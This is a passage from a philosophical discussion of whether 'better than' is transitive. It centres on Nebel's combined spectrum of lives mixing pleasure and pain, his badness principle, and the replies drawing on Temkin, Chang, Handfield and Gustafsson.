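Nebel argues that the Rachels–Temkin reasoning, which leaves us unable to rank the outcomes in a circle, also leaves us unable to tell the good ones from the bad ones and choose accordingly. His *combined spectrum* consists of 26 lives that contain both pleasure and pain and are otherwise neutral.

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 years, mild | 1 year of agony |
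| B | 50,331,648 years, slightly stronger | 2 years, slightly milder |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, a little short of ecstasy | 16,777,216 years, mild |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | 33,554,432 years, milder still |

Each step halves the time spent in pleasure, doubles the time spent in pain, and changes the intensities only slightly. Anyone who accepts the steps in the ordinary chains should therefore think each life is much worse than the one before. But anyone who thinks agony outweighs any amount of mild pain, and ecstasy any amount of mild pleasure, should also think A is a bad life and Z a good one.

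Nebel adds what he calls the badness principle, that anything worse than something bad is also bad. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad, and so on to Z. But Z is good. The derivation doesn't use transitivity, so rejecting transitivity doesn't block it. Rachels and Temkin would have to say either that something good can be worse than something bad, or that nothing is good or bad at all. People who accept the conclusion of the pain argument avoid this problem, because they can think that A is good, Z is bad and every step makes things worse.

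An example of Temkin's might count against the badness principle. A head starts out evenly covered with hair, and at each step it gains a lot of hair but the hair becomes slightly less evenly spread. Each head seems hairier than the last, but eventually there is a bald patch six inches across. So perhaps something hairier than a hairy head can be bald. Nebel replies that whatever makes a head hairier should also count towards its being hairy. He adds that if a good outcome is one we have strong reason to want, then someone who rejects the parallel principle for goodness may have to want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and yet not want the second. He doubts that anyone could have these attitudes together.

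On a more radical defence, "better" is relative to a point of view that shifts as we move along the chain, so no single point of view yields a circle. Nebel, who has explored such a view elsewhere, thinks it fails here. If we are deciding which of the 26 lives a new person will have, we judge them all from one neutral standpoint, and each still seems worse than the one before it.

The combined spectrum is also a problem for Chang's view that some neighbours are on a par. If two things are comparable, and one is bad and the other isn't, the bad one is surely worse. So if A is bad, and B is either worse than A or on a par with it, B must be bad too. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so Z must again be bad. Handfield's appeal to gaps avoids this result only if the neighbours can't be compared at all, which is hard to believe of two lives so alike.

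### What is left without transitivity

Someone could also reject transitivity without accepting a circle, by holding that every step is a change for the worse but that the mild pains are neither worse nor less bad than the torture. This avoids the simplest money pump and the dominance argument, which requires A to be worse than Z. But most people who hold the end judgment think the torture is much worse, and Handfield notes that Gustafsson has built a money pump for preferences that are intransitive but not circular.

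Either way, the steps no longer imply that enough hangnails are worse than a torture, though each step still holds. If the only options are the torture and its neighbour in the chain, she should still choose the torture, and the same goes for each pair further down the chain.

She also has to be more careful about how she chooses. Temkin gives the example of a buyer considering seven cars who test-drives two, discards the worse, compares the winner with the third, and so on, finding the best car in six comparisons. This method is reliable only if a discarded car can't be better than the eventual winner, and transitivity guarantees this. Without transitivity, the buyer needs some reason to think that "better than" doesn't run in a circle among these seven cars.

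Nor does she escape the hypersensitivity that Pummer objects to, because it returns as soon as she compares each pain directly with the torture.
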